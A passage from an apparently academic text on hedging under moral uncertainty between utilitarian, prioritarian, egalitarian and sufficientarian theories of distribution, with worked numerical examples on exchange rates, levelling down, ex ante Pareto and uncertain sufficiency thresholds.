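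A broad rule needs a measure over possible options, which sets how much each part of the range counts. The variance rule needs one even in a single decision, because its result otherwise depends on how we count the options. Suppose B could be carried out at either of two identical clinics, and we list these as separate options. The rule's *k* then falls from 20.1 to 17.9, and A wins because we listed B twice. If we give each version half of B's original weight, *k* stays at 20.1.

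Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base the measure on the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities that person would assign to facing various sets of options before learning anything about the world. They do not use current probabilities because the exchange rate would then change with every new piece of information.

To see how much depends on the measure, suppose each person's level in a possible option is equally likely to be anywhere between two limits, independently of everyone else's. These are the resulting exchange rates:

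| Possible levels | *k*, equal range | *k*, equal variance | Choice at equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 10 | 12.2 | A |
| 0 to 400 | 20 | 24.5 | B |
| 81 to 121 | 20 | 20.0 | B |

If we learned that lives could reach 400, we would therefore have a reason to switch from A to B, even though nobody in either option is above 100. Excluding very bad lives from the measure can have the same effect, because including them reduces the prioritarian's influence over ordinary choices.

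If there is no highest possible level, the utilitarian theory has no finite range, so Lockhart's rule cannot be applied. Equalizing variance can still work if the measure makes extreme levels rare enough. But if g is −1/*w* and levels between 0 and 100 are equally likely, the prioritarian variance is infinite, and no rescaling can make it equal to the utilitarian variance. The variance is infinite because of levels near zero, where this prioritarian's concern for the badly off is strongest.

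### True comparisons or fair procedures

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes for these rules. A rule might describe how the theories really compare. It might replace the real comparisons, so that theories with very high stakes do not determine everything. Or it might supply a scale for theories that cannot be compared.

MacAskill and colleagues reject the first purpose. One of their examples uses the earlier pair of utilitarian theories that differ only over whether animals count. The options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The theory that counts animals values each one at half a human. If both theories are scaled to run from 0 to 100, the world with 100 humans is worth 100 on the theory that counts only humans and 20 on the other, even though the theories agree on how much a human is worth.

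The same thing happens with the utilitarian and the pluralist egalitarian in the three-person example. If both value total well-being equally, *k* should be 1. The range rule sets it at 0.45, as if the egalitarian cared less than half as much about well-being as the utilitarian does. Adding D raises *k* to 1.27, which would mean the egalitarian cares more about well-being than the utilitarian does.

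The sudden loss of influence in the sufficientarian example is also a special case of one of their objections. They imagine someone who stops believing in the value of art, then in reasons to help others, and finally in the value of his own happiness. He would naturally say that less was at stake after each step. But if equal range or equal variance were the correct way to compare theories, the total at stake would stay the same until the last step and then drop to zero. Such rules also exclude amplified theories, since they give the same scale to every theory with the same pattern of scores.

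Lockhart's appeal to fairness does not answer these objections. In *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Sepielli (2006) objects to treating theories equally when they differ on how much is at stake. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, he adds that a theory is not something one can treat fairly or unfairly. He also thinks it odd that what we ought to do should depend on a scaling method from outside the theories.

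MacAskill and colleagues accept much of this but still recommend normalising by variance for the third purpose. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake for a prioritarian than for a utilitarian, an equal-say rule cannot get it wrong. The decision-maker still has to choose, and it seems reasonable to avoid a method that favours one theory for no reason. On this view, the exchange rate can change without contradiction because it is not a claim about the theories.

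This is a good answer to the complaint about stakes, but it does not help with option D. The result of a fair procedure should not depend on irrelevant details, but under the narrow rules the choice between A and B depends on an option that nobody wants. An official who preferred A could get it by adding D to the committee's list. A broad rule would prevent this, but the committee would first have to agree on a measure over all possible distributions, and the principle of equal say does not determine which one to use.

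## Can hedging favour an option that is worse for some and better for nobody?

Whichever rule sets the exchange rate, someone with enough credence in the egalitarian theory from the three-person example will choose C over B. Yet C leaves the first person with 28 fewer units than B and the second with 13 fewer, while the third has 36 either way. Critics of egalitarianism think such a change is not better in any respect. If they are right, the theory deserves less credence, but a hedger who still gives it some credence has to decide how to treat options like C.

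### The levelling-down objection

In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) imagines a natural disaster in which the better off lose all their extra resources and become as badly off as everyone else. If inequality is in itself bad, this disaster is in one way a change for the better, although it helps nobody. On the same view, blinding the sighted in a world where some people are blind would also be in one way an improvement. Parfit calls the appeal to such cases the levelling-down objection. Critics have to claim that levelling down would be in no way good, because egalitarians who also value well-being can agree that it would be wrong.

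Parfit distinguishes three kinds of egalitarian. Pure egalitarians care only about equality. Strong egalitarians also value well-being, but think that greater inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when nobody is worse off. Moderate egalitarians think that the benefits always outweigh the inequality in such cases.

Parfit disagrees with critics who dismiss the moderate position as trivial, and gives an example with three outcomes. The table shows each outcome's score under the egalitarian formula, with each half of the population treated as one person.

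| | Utilitarian total | Moderate (λ = 1.5) | Strong (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Half at 100, half at 200 | 300 | 225 | 150 |
| Half at 70, half at 200 | 270 | 172.5 | 75 |

The moderate favours the second outcome, which is worse for nobody than the first, but rejects the third, where the total is 70 units higher than in the first. A utilitarian would prefer the third outcome to the first, so the moderate's concern for equality affects how they rank the outcomes.

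Temkin accepts that levelling down is in one way good. In a passage Parfit quotes, he says that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everybody is, but he denies that we should therefore blind everybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." Egalitarians therefore need not favour levelling down overall. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that a theory can rank outcomes correctly and still be mistaken about what makes them better or worse.

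Temkin also explains why the objection seems so strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it relies on the principle that an outcome cannot be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He rejects this principle because of cases like this one. A woman can conceive a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will be happy. If she does not wait, the outcome seems worse even though it is worse for nobody, since the first child would otherwise never have existed and the second never will.

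Parfit answers that the objection does not need the principle. Someone could believe that keeping a promise makes an outcome better even if it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in equal misery. The philosopher Nils Holtug asks whether four people at 1, 1, 5 and 5 are in any way better off as a group than the same people at 3, 7, 10 and 15. The gaps are smaller in the first case, but the worst off have much less. Even the egalitarian with λ = 3 prefers the second distribution overall, by 5.75 to 0.

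Parfit concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive. We agree, so we think it should lower a person's credence in egalitarianism without reducing it to zero. Some of that credence might move to prioritarianism, which also favours the worse off but does not imply that levelling down is good in any way.

### When a hedge violates the Pareto principle

As noted earlier, the egalitarian formula violates the Pareto principle for three people if λ is above 1.5. In a group of *N* people, a one-unit gain to the best-off person widens that person's gaps with the other *N* − 1 people and changes the score by

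1 − λ(*N* − 1) / *N*

Giving the best-off person one more unit lowers the score if λ is greater than *N* / (*N* − 1), a limit that falls as the group grows. If λ is below that limit, the theory satisfies the Pareto principle. This is because a unit adds least to the score when it goes to the best-off person, so if it raises the score even then, a gain to anyone does.

Suppose someone has credence *q* in the theory with λ = 3 and 1 − *q* in utilitarianism, and counts total well-being as equally valuable on both. As before, averaging the two theories only reduces the penalty, which is now 3*q*. For three people, the penalty exceeds 1.5 if *q* is above 0.5, and the hedger then ranks outcomes as a strong egalitarian would. If *q* is below 0.5, they rank outcomes as a moderate egalitarian would, even though neither theory is moderate.

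To see when this affects the choice between B and C, we can work out how much a unit of well-being counts for each person. It counts 1 + 2*q* for the worst off, 1 for the middle person and 1 − 2*q* for the best off. Since C takes 28 units from the best off and 13 from the middle person,

EC(B) − EC(C) = 28(1 − 2*q*) + 13 = 41 − 56*q*

C therefore beats B if *q* is above about 0.73. A hedger with *q* at 0.6 chooses B, but would reject an extra unit for the first person in B, even if it took nothing from anyone else, because it would lower B's expected choiceworthiness by 0.2.

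These thresholds assume an exchange rate of 1 between the two theories' scores. Other rates give different results.

| Utilitarian units per egalitarian unit (*k*) | Some violation if *q* is above | C beats B if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Lockhart's range rule gives the rate of 0.45 for the original three options and the rate of 1.27 when option D, which leaves everyone at 0, is added. A hedger who uses this rule and has 70 per cent credence in the egalitarian theory chooses B from the original three options but levels down to C when D is added.

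If every theory in the hedge satisfies the Pareto principle, hedging cannot favour an option that is worse for some and better for nobody, whatever the exchange rate between the theories. When an option is better for someone and worse for nobody, each theory gives it a higher score, so the weighted sum is higher too. The sum is still higher if some theories are indifferent to certain gains, as the total-shortfall view is, provided the hedge gives at least some credence to utilitarianism.

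### Three responses

A hedger could accept the result. Someone with 80 per cent credence in the strong egalitarian theory thinks C is probably better than B, and it would be odd for them to act as if they were certain it is worse. But the decision-maker would then have to tell two people that they will lose 41 units between them and that nobody will gain. Accepting the result is hardest to defend when the exchange rate is high, because at *k* = 10 MEC recommends C to someone 75 per cent confident in utilitarianism.

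Another response is to give no weight to any theory that ever prefers an option that is worse for some and better for nobody. The hedge then satisfies the Pareto principle at every exchange rate. But this response treats the levelling-down objection as decisive, and it gives an egalitarian theory full weight at λ = 1.49 but none at λ = 1.51.

Excluding the strong theory can also change choices that have nothing to do with levelling down. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and *k* is 1. The penalty is 0.9, so the hedge already satisfies the Pareto principle, and MEC recommends B over A by 132.2 to 110.4. If we exclude the strong theory and give its credence to utilitarianism, MEC recommends A, where the third person is at 4 instead of 36. If we give the credence to the theory with λ = 1.49, MEC still recommends B, but only narrowly. Someone who excludes a theory therefore has to decide which theory to give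 its credence to.

The hedger could instead keep every theory but first remove any option that is worse than another available option for someone and better for nobody, then use MEC to choose from the rest. With *q* at 0.8, this removes C and selects B. But this rule can work against the people it seems to protect. Suppose B is unavailable and another option leaves the first person at 200 and the other two at 36.

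| | A | C | New option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 100, 64, 4 | 36, 36, 36 | 200, 36, 36 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, *q* = 0.8 | 14.4 | **108** | 9.6 |

If only A and C are available, the hedger chooses C. When we add the new option, the limit removes C, because the new option is better for the first person and worse for nobody. MEC then recommends A over the new option. So a rule against levelling down leaves the worst-off person at 4 instead of 36, because of an option the hedger does not take.

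A hedger can avoid this by limiting the penalty instead of the options. If the penalty always stays below 1.5, three-person outcomes always have a single ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle. With a penalty of 1.49, the hedger would choose the new option from the table, leaving the worst off at 36. However, the ranking then stops responding to the hedger's credence, so someone with *q* at 0.5 would make the same choices as someone certain of the strong theory. This seems acceptable for a public authority that has to justify its decisions to the people affected, but it departs from MEC.

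### A gamble that is better for each person

Prioritarians never favour levelling down, but they face a related problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we can either toss a fair coin that will leave one of two people at 80 and the other at 20, or leave both at 49 for certain. The coin toss gives each person an expected level of 50.

We assume for now that a prospect is better for a person if it gives them more expected well-being. The third premise of Harsanyi's theorem, known as ex ante Pareto, then favours the gamble. ("Ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved.)

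| | Gamble | 49 each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total well-being | **100** | 98 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 13.42 | **14** |
| Equal credences, *k* = 20 | 184.2 | **189** |

The hedger chooses 49 each, although the gamble gives both people a better prospect. At equal credences, this happens whenever *k* is above about 3.4, so even a rate of 4 is enough, though it gave the prioritarian little influence in the three-person example.

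The second row of the table uses ex post prioritarianism, which scores each possible outcome by the sum of transformed levels and then takes the expected value. Any positive credence in this theory brings a conflict with ex ante Pareto, which we can prove in two steps:

1. Compare the gamble with 50 each for certain. The utilitarian is indifferent, but the ex post prioritarian prefers 50 each, because g is strictly concave. Any positive credence in the prioritarian theory therefore decides the matter in favour of 50 each.
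2. Both scores are continuous, so the hedger still prefers the certain option if we lower both people's level by a small enough amount. The gamble now gives each person a higher expected level, but the hedger rejects it.

A low credence in prioritarianism reduces the conflict but does not remove it. The next table shows the guaranteed level for both people that a hedger with *k* = 20 considers exactly as good as the gamble.

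| Credence in utilitarianism | Guaranteed level |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 99% | 49.93 |
| 90% | 49.3 |
| 50% | 47.0 |
| 0% | 45 |

Scoring outcomes by their equally distributed equivalents does not help here. It solved the prioritarian's problem in Ord's case, where the gamble left both people equally well off, but in this case every possible result of the gamble is equivalent to only 45 for each person.

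Egalitarians have the same difficulty if they rank prospects by the expected score of their outcomes. With two people, the egalitarian formula favours 49 each if λ is above about 0.07, so a moderate who never prefers levelling down can still violate ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi's theorem implies that every other non-utilitarian theory that follows expected utility theory does too. Excluding every theory that violates ex ante Pareto would therefore rule out far more than excluding strong egalitarianism would. Among theories that follow expected utility theory, only utilitarianism would be left, with nothing to hedge between.

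The assumption about what makes a prospect better for a person is open to doubt. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, points out that Parfit at first treated the size of a benefit as unrelated to risk, but later essentially assumed a measure on which more expected well-being always makes a prospect better. On the earlier approach, the value of a prospect for a person might instead be the expected square root of their well-being. The gamble would then be only as good for each person as 45 for certain, and an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root would satisfy ex ante Pareto.

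This would not help the hedger with equal credences, who would violate the principle in the opposite direction. An alternative of 46 each would be better for both people than the gamble, but the hedger would choose the gamble because its total is higher. For this hedger always to satisfy ex ante Pareto, the value of a person's prospect would have to follow the hedger's own mixed function, h. It would be a strange coincidence if what is good for people under risk depended on the hedger's credences.

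### Applying priority to prospects

If we keep the original assumption, prioritarians can satisfy ex ante Pareto by changing the order of the calculation. Ex ante prioritarians first calculate each person's expected well-being, then transform these expected values and add them up. The gamble scores √50 + √50, or about 14.14, against 14 for the certain option, so they choose the gamble. A hedger who divides their credence between this theory and utilitarianism will also choose it.

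However, ex ante prioritarians violate a condition called state dominance, under which one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better however the uncertainty is resolved. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one person will be at 80 and the other at 20, which these prioritarians consider a worse outcome than 49 each.

This makes the theory hard to combine with MEC. For theories that obey expected utility theory, we can score every possible outcome on every theory, then weight the scores by probabilities and credences in either order. We can't do this for ex ante prioritarianism, because no scores for the possible outcomes have expected values that reproduce its ranking of gambles. We could instead use the theory's score for the whole prospect. But we would then need another reason to treat differences between those scores as differences in choiceworthiness, because the usual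 way of deriving the size of such differences from a ranking of gambles assumes expected utility theory.

Even if we use the scores for whole prospects, the recommendation depends on when the hedger applies the method. Suppose the hedger has equal credence in utilitarianism and ex ante prioritarianism, with *k* = 20, and can still change the result after the coin has landed. Before the toss, the gamble scores 191.4 and 49 each scores 189, so the hedger plans to take the gamble. After the toss, the hedger knows who would be at 20, so the gamble's outcome scores only 184.2 and the hedger switches to 49 each. Following the method at each step therefore gives both people an expected level of 49 when they could have had 50. Alexandrie notes that Gustafsson has proved a general result of this kind, that ex ante prioritarianism violates a version of ex ante Pareto for sequences of choices.

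### Risks to one person and conflicts between two

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that ex post prioritarianism treats a risk to one person like a conflict between two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a patient, Anandi, who has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment. Doctors have to treat her before they know which she will develop. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at a well-being level of 4 if her impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. Treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 or 10 respectively.

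Anandi's expected level is 6 with the treatment for the slight impairment and 5.5 with the treatment for the severe one. But the ex post prioritarian prefers to treat the severe impairment, by 2.323 to 2.288. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores a good justification the doctors could give Anandi for treating the slight impairment, which is that it is better for her in expectation.

Now suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Treatment would raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The numbers are the same as in Anandi's case, so the ex post prioritarian treats Bernard for the same reason. But if the doctors treat Chimwala, they cannot justify this to Bernard by pointing to what he might have gained. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians fail to take seriously the difference between one person's possible lives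 and the lives of different people.

A hedger between utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism faces the same objection. At equal credences, they treat the severe impairment in both cases if *k* is above about 14.4, and the slight one in both cases if it is below. No exchange rate or credence makes them choose differently in the two cases. But a hedger between utilitarianism and egalitarianism can choose differently. If we consider Anandi by herself, there is no inequality, so this hedger maximises her expected well-being. They treat Bernard if the penalty for inequality is above 0.4.

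McCarthy (2008), in *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II*, concludes that ex post prioritarianism is too implausible to be a serious rival to utilitarianism. He finds the ex ante version defensible, but thinks it needs a very different motivation from the usual ones, and that most prioritarians should return to utilitarianism.

Parfit replies by rejecting ex ante Pareto. He argues that an act can be worse in expectation for everyone it affects and still be better for the person who turns out to be badly off. In our first gamble, we know in advance that somebody will end up at 20, and that this person would be 29 units better off with the certain option. Parfit sees no moral difference between this and a case in which we know who that person is. He also thinks that ex ante Pareto favours utilitarianism from the start, because it is based only on each person's self-interest and leaves out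 any reason to give priority to the worse off.

This is persuasive for the gamble between two people, but less so for Anandi, who may turn out not to be badly off at all. Parfit argues that when we decide for someone whose wishes we do not know, we should be more cautious than that person might rationally be. If Anandi could tell the doctors that she preferred the other treatment, he thinks they should respect her choice. He also points out that in the real world most other people may be better off than Anandi would be with the severe impairment, which would give an egalitarian a reason to treat that impairment too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this, and say that they object to the prioritarian explanation of what the doctors should do.

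Parfit tests the explanation by imagining a world where inequality is impossible. There is an equal chance that everyone will suffer greatly or that everyone will be very happy. We can prepare either to relieve some of the suffering or to give people a slightly larger benefit if they are happy. Egalitarians have no reason to prepare to relieve the suffering, which has the smaller expected benefit, since everyone will be equally well off whatever we do. Parfit thinks we should still do so, which supports the prioritarian explanation.

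Parfit does accept that people's prospects matter as well as outcomes. Suppose Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless we treat them, and we can treat only one, who will then live to 80. An ex post prioritarian is indifferent between saving Jack and tossing a coin to decide whom to save. Parfit thinks we ought to toss the coin, because this gives each a life expectancy of 60 instead of one 80 and the other 40. He therefore adds a principle that benefits, or chances of benefits, matter more the worse off people are or can expect to be.

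He uses this principle to explain why a gamble can be acceptable when it affects one person but not when it affects two. In the first case, Jack will live to 70 with the ordinary treatment, and another treatment would give him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. In the second case, Jack and Jill will both live to 70 with the ordinary treatment. The alternative is equally likely to result in Jack living to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack living to 70 and Jill to 90. The possible gain of 20 years and the possible loss of 10 are the same in both cases. But the gamble raises Jack's life expectancy to 75 in the first case and lowers it to 65 in the second, so there is more reason against it in the second.

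Someone who divides their credence between the ex post and ex ante theories would make similar choices and also toss the coin. But they would still violate ex ante Pareto. With equal credences, and both theories' scores in the same units, they would prefer 49 each, which scores 14, to the original gamble between 80 and 20, which scores about 13.8.

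## What if one is unsure how much is enough?

A decision-maker can know exactly how well off everyone will be and still not know how much is enough. The sufficientarian in the three-person example was certain that the threshold is 49 and that what matters is the total shortfall below it. Most people who find sufficientarianism convincing are less sure where the threshold lies and how to count shortfalls below it.

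### Three ways to count

The simplest method is to count the people below the threshold. *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability* (Cato 2024) traces this headcount rule to Frankfurt, and *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) lists Dale Dorsey, Edward Page and John Roemer among its other advocates. A second method is the total-shortfall formula. A third gives deep shortfalls extra weight, for example by squaring each one before adding, so that one person 20 units short counts as much as four people each 10 units short.

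With a threshold of 60, the methods disagree about the three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 100, 64, 4 | 64, 49, 36 | 36, 36, 36 |
| People below 60 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| Total shortfall | 56 | **35** | 72 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 3,136 | **697** | 1,728 |

Counting the people below 60 favors A, which has one, over B, which has two. It makes no difference that the person in A is at 4, while the two in B are at 49 and 36.

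The choice also depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Headcount | Total shortfall | Squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | B or C | B or C | B or C |
| 49 | A or B | B | B |
| 60 | A | B | B |
| 90 | A | A | B |
| 120 | No preference | A | B |
| 200 | No preference | A | A |

The option with the smallest total shortfall changes from B to A when the threshold passes 81. Once the threshold is at least 100, nobody in any option is above it, so the total shortfall is three times the threshold, minus total well-being. Minimizing the shortfall then means maximizing total well-being, so the sufficientarian ranks these options as a utilitarian does. If shortfalls are squared, the change to A happens only at a threshold of about 166.

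*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* notes that the headcount rule can favour a very unequal distribution when there is not enough for everyone to reach the threshold, and that it conflicts with the Pigou–Dalton condition. But Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, thinks philosophers have dismissed headcounts too quickly. If nobody below a certain level will survive an injury, it may be right to save as many people as possible instead of bringing everyone a little closer to survival. In Timmer's framework, a headcount can be combined with other principles that govern distribution on each side of the threshold.

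Someone unsure whether to count the people below the threshold or add up their shortfalls needs to decide how many units of shortfall one person counts for. At a threshold of 60, A has one fewer person below the threshold than B, but its total shortfall is 21 units larger. Given equal credence in the two methods, MEC recommends A if one person counts for more than 21 units.

### An uncertain threshold and total shortfall

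Now suppose a hedger is sure that total shortfall is the right measure but unsure of the threshold. It is natural to treat a unit of shortfall as equally important whatever the threshold is, because total-shortfall theories with different thresholds already agree about how much to help people who are below all of them. The weight of a small benefit to someone at level *w* then follows in three steps:

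1. If the threshold T is above *w*, one more unit of well-being removes one unit of shortfall.
2. If T is at or below *w*, there is no shortfall to remove.
3. The expected reduction per unit is therefore the probability that T is above *w*.

In symbols,

weight(*w*) = P(T > *w*)

This probability never increases as *w* rises, because any threshold above a high level is also above every lower level. The weights therefore decline gradually, even though the hedger believes the true theory has a sharp threshold.

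If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70, a benefit has a weight of 1 up to level 30. The weight then falls by 1/40 per unit, to 0.5 at level 50 and 0 at level 70. The expected shortfall of a person at level *w* is 50 − *w* up to level 30 and (70 − *w*)² / 80 from there to 70. The total expected shortfall is 46.5 for A, 20.4 for B and 43.4 for C, so the hedger chooses B.

Someone certain that the threshold is 50 would also choose B, but would count the person at 49 in B as only 1 unit short. The hedger counts that person as 5.5 units short, because the threshold may be as high as 70.

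The hedger's curve resembles a prioritarian one but is flat at both ends. As with a known threshold, transfers between people certainly below the threshold change nothing, and benefits to people certainly above it don't count.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the weight falls steadily across the whole range and the expected shortfall is (100 − *w*)² / 200. This hedger ranks people's lives between 0 and 100 in the same way as someone who is certain that the threshold is 100 and squares every shortfall. More generally, any set of weights that falls from 1 at the bottom of the scale to 0 at the top matches some distribution of credence over thresholds.

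These results bear on a common objection to sufficientarianism. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, quotes Richard Arneson's complaint that levels of flourishing form a smooth continuum, with no way to single out one as enough. Paula Casal, quoted by Cato, adds that it is surprising to attach so much importance to a threshold while being so unsure where it is. Hedging partly answers Casal, since the less sure someone is, the less any particular level matters to their choices. It does not answer Arneson, because if no level is special, the hedger has no reason to believe in any threshold and should move that credence to a view such as prioritarianism, although the weights might barely change.

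Uncertainty is also different from vagueness. Cato thinks that for some levels of well-being there is no fact about whether they are enough, and ranks two distributions only if their ranking is the same for every threshold in an interval. Timmer mentions other ways to treat people in an unclear range: counting them as below the threshold, putting the burden of proof on anyone who says they have enough, or leaving the matter to officials' discretion. MEC instead gives partial weight to their benefits, which makes sense only if we can reasonably assign probabilities to possible thresholds.

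### An uncertain threshold and a headcount

For someone who counts heads, the value of a person at level *w* is the probability that *w* is enough:

value(*w*) = P(T ≤ *w*)

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70, this value is 0 up to level 30, (*w* − 30) / 40 between levels 30 and 70, and 1 above level 70. The expected number of people with enough is 1.85 in A, 1.475 in B and 0.45 in C. The hedger therefore chooses A, but someone who had the same beliefs about the threshold and measured total shortfall would choose B.

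The person at 4 in A adds nothing to the expected number of people with enough, and would still add nothing at 29. Benefits raise this number only in the range where the threshold might be, and raise it most where the hedger thinks the threshold is most likely to be. Suppose the probability peaks at 50 and falls evenly to zero at 30 and 70, and two people are both at 40. The expected number with enough is 0.25. Taking 5 units from one and giving them to the other raises it to 0.31. Maximising the expected number therefore favours making one of two equally badly off people even worse off for the sake of the other.

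A headcount can also become equivalent to utilitarianism. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a person at level *w* has a *w*/100 chance of having enough, and so counts for *w*/100. The expected numbers of people with enough in A, B and C are 1.68, 1.49 and 1.08, which are the utilitarian totals divided by 100. Someone with no credence in utilitarianism would therefore rank these options as a utilitarian does.

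Uncertainty about the threshold helps answer a standard objection to the headcount rule, which maximises the number of people who have enough. Cato considers moving from a distribution with one person at 9 and another at 10,000 to one with both at 11. If the threshold is certainly 10, the headcount rule favours the move, which takes 9,989 units from one person and gives the other 2. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50, the move reduces the expected number of people with enough from 1 to 0.05, so someone maximising that number rejects it. But they would still accept a move from 49 and 10,000 to 51 each, because nobody at 51 could be below the threshold. Rejecting that move as well requires some credence in a theory, such as utilitarianism, that counts losses to people who have enough.

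### Units or shares of the threshold

The weights for total shortfall depend on measuring it in units of well-being. We could instead measure it as a share of the threshold, (T − *w*) / T, so that someone at level 0 has a shortfall of 1 whatever the threshold is. Each unit of well-being below the threshold then matters more if the threshold is low. For someone who thinks thresholds of 30 and 60 are equally likely, a one-unit benefit at level 20 counts twice as much as one at level 50 if we measure in units, but three times as much if we measure in shares.

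With the threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70, the weights compare as follows, taking the weight below level 30 as 1:

| Recipient's level | Measured in units | Measured in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or below | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 70 or above | 0 | 0 |

Using shares gives more weight to the worse off, which can change a decision. Suppose we can raise either one person from 20 to 24 or another from 45 to 54.

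| Expected improvement in | 20 to 24 | 45 to 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough | 0 | **0.225** |
| Total shortfall in units | 4 | **4.6** |
| Total shortfall in shares | **0.085** | 0.078 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | **224** | 96 |

Measuring shortfalls in units favours the larger benefit to the better-off person, while measuring them as shares of the threshold favours the smaller benefit to the worse-off person. The idea that people should have enough doesn't imply either method. They are different ways of comparing value across sufficientarian theories. Measuring in units gives a unit the same value in every theory when the person receiving it is below every threshold, while measuring in shares gives a life at zero the same shortfall in every theory.

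Unlike units, shares also depend on where we set the zero of well-being. If we lowered the zero by 100, every possible threshold would be between 130 and 170, and one unit would be a similar share of each. Measuring in shares would then favour raising the second person from 45 to 54 on the original scale. An authority that has no clear idea what a life at zero is like therefore has a reason to use units.

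The last row of the table uses squared shortfalls, which give extra weight to deep ones. The weight of a small benefit is then proportional to the recipient's expected shortfall, so it keeps rising as their level falls below 30. A benefit at level 4 counts 9.2 times as much as one at level 50, compared with twice as much for total shortfall in units. Cato's formula has a similar effect. A person's contribution is g(*w*) up to the threshold and stays at g(T) above it. If the threshold is uncertain, the weight of a small benefit is the slope of g at the person's level multiplied by the probability that the threshold is higher, and both factors favour the worse off.

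### Several thresholds at once

Some sufficientarians think more than one threshold matters. Benbaji proposes at least three. Below the lowest, someone loses the mental capacities that make them a person. The second separates pain from its absence and is closely related to the poverty line. Above the third, any small benefit is a luxury. Benbaji measures the second and third at particular times in a life, rather than over the whole life as we do here.

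On Benbaji's view, a benefit matters more the more thresholds there are above the recipient. A worse-off person gets no priority over someone between the same two thresholds. Hedging between possible thresholds can produce the same stepped pattern. If someone measures total shortfall and thinks that thresholds of 20, 50 and 80 are equally likely, a benefit has a weight of 1 below 20, 2/3 between 20 and 50, 1/3 between 50 and 80, and 0 above 80. Adding some credence in utilitarianism gives benefits above 80 some weight too, as Benbaji does.

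The resemblance is incomplete. Benbaji thinks the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it. He would cure one young person of a deadly disease before giving 100,000 people with the disease one very pleasant day each, even if the pleasant days add up to more well-being. A hedger who sums shortfalls has no such preference. Another of Benbaji's arguments is closer to counting the people below a line. He imagines that we can either stop one person from falling from just above −30 to −31, where they would cease to be a person, or raise another from −25 to −20. He thinks the first is more urgent, although the benefit is much smaller. The urgency seems to depend on which side of the line the person ends up on, and a stepped weight gives the same answer only if the step is very large.

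Benbaji also describes a view he calls weak sufficientarianism, on which the priority given to worse-off people shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold, and benefits above the threshold still matter, but equally, however well off the recipient is. A hedger who combines utilitarianism with a threshold that could be anywhere in a range gets very close to this view. Benbaji treats weak sufficientarianism as a version of the priority view, and Cato says that even Benbaji's stepped view is essentially prioritarianism with jumps.

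Robert Huseby's version of sufficientarianism has two thresholds, with the higher one at the level where people are content with their lives. Huseby gives some benefits absolute priority over others. Under a hedge over shortfall theories, no benefit has absolute priority, and a benefit to someone below both thresholds counts at most a fixed number of times as much as the same benefit to someone between them.

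### The shift thesis

Many critics object to the negative thesis, the claim that distribution stops mattering once everyone has enough. In *Reply to Critics* (2017), Shields replaces this thesis with a shift thesis, but keeps the claim that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people. The weight of our reasons to give someone one more unit of benefit usually changes as the person becomes better off. Shields holds that the rate of this change shifts abruptly once the person has enough.

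In *Why not More Equality?*, Pierre-Etienne Vandamme sees this as the main merit of Shields's account, because egalitarians can accept it and still object to inequality above the threshold. The thesis gives no guidance above the threshold, as Shields accepts, so it has to be combined with other principles.

Someone might hedge between utilitarianism and a view that minimizes total shortfall below a known threshold. If they give the two views equal credence and set the exchange rate between them at 1, a benefit below the threshold counts twice as much as one above it, and all benefits above it count equally. Their weighting has exactly the kind of shift that Shields describes, and they reject the negative thesis.

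An uncertain threshold weakens the resemblance. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70, the hedger's weights abruptly start falling at 30 and abruptly stop at 70, with no shift at 50, the average of the possible thresholds. If the probabilities tail off smoothly towards the ends of the range, the weights don't change abruptly at any level, so the shift thesis is false of them.

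Shields suggests two ways a shift could arise. Some reasons stop applying once they are fully satisfied. A shift can also occur when a reason that weakens as people become better off falls below one that stays constant. The utilitarian and square-root prioritarian weights from the earlier sections cross in this way, at level 100 if *k* is 20. If only the stronger reason counted, the weight of a benefit would fall until level 100 and then stay constant, which would make 100 a threshold in Shields's sense. But MEC adds the two weights, so the hedger's curve has no kink at level 100.

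### Bukoski's argument for a guaranteed minimum

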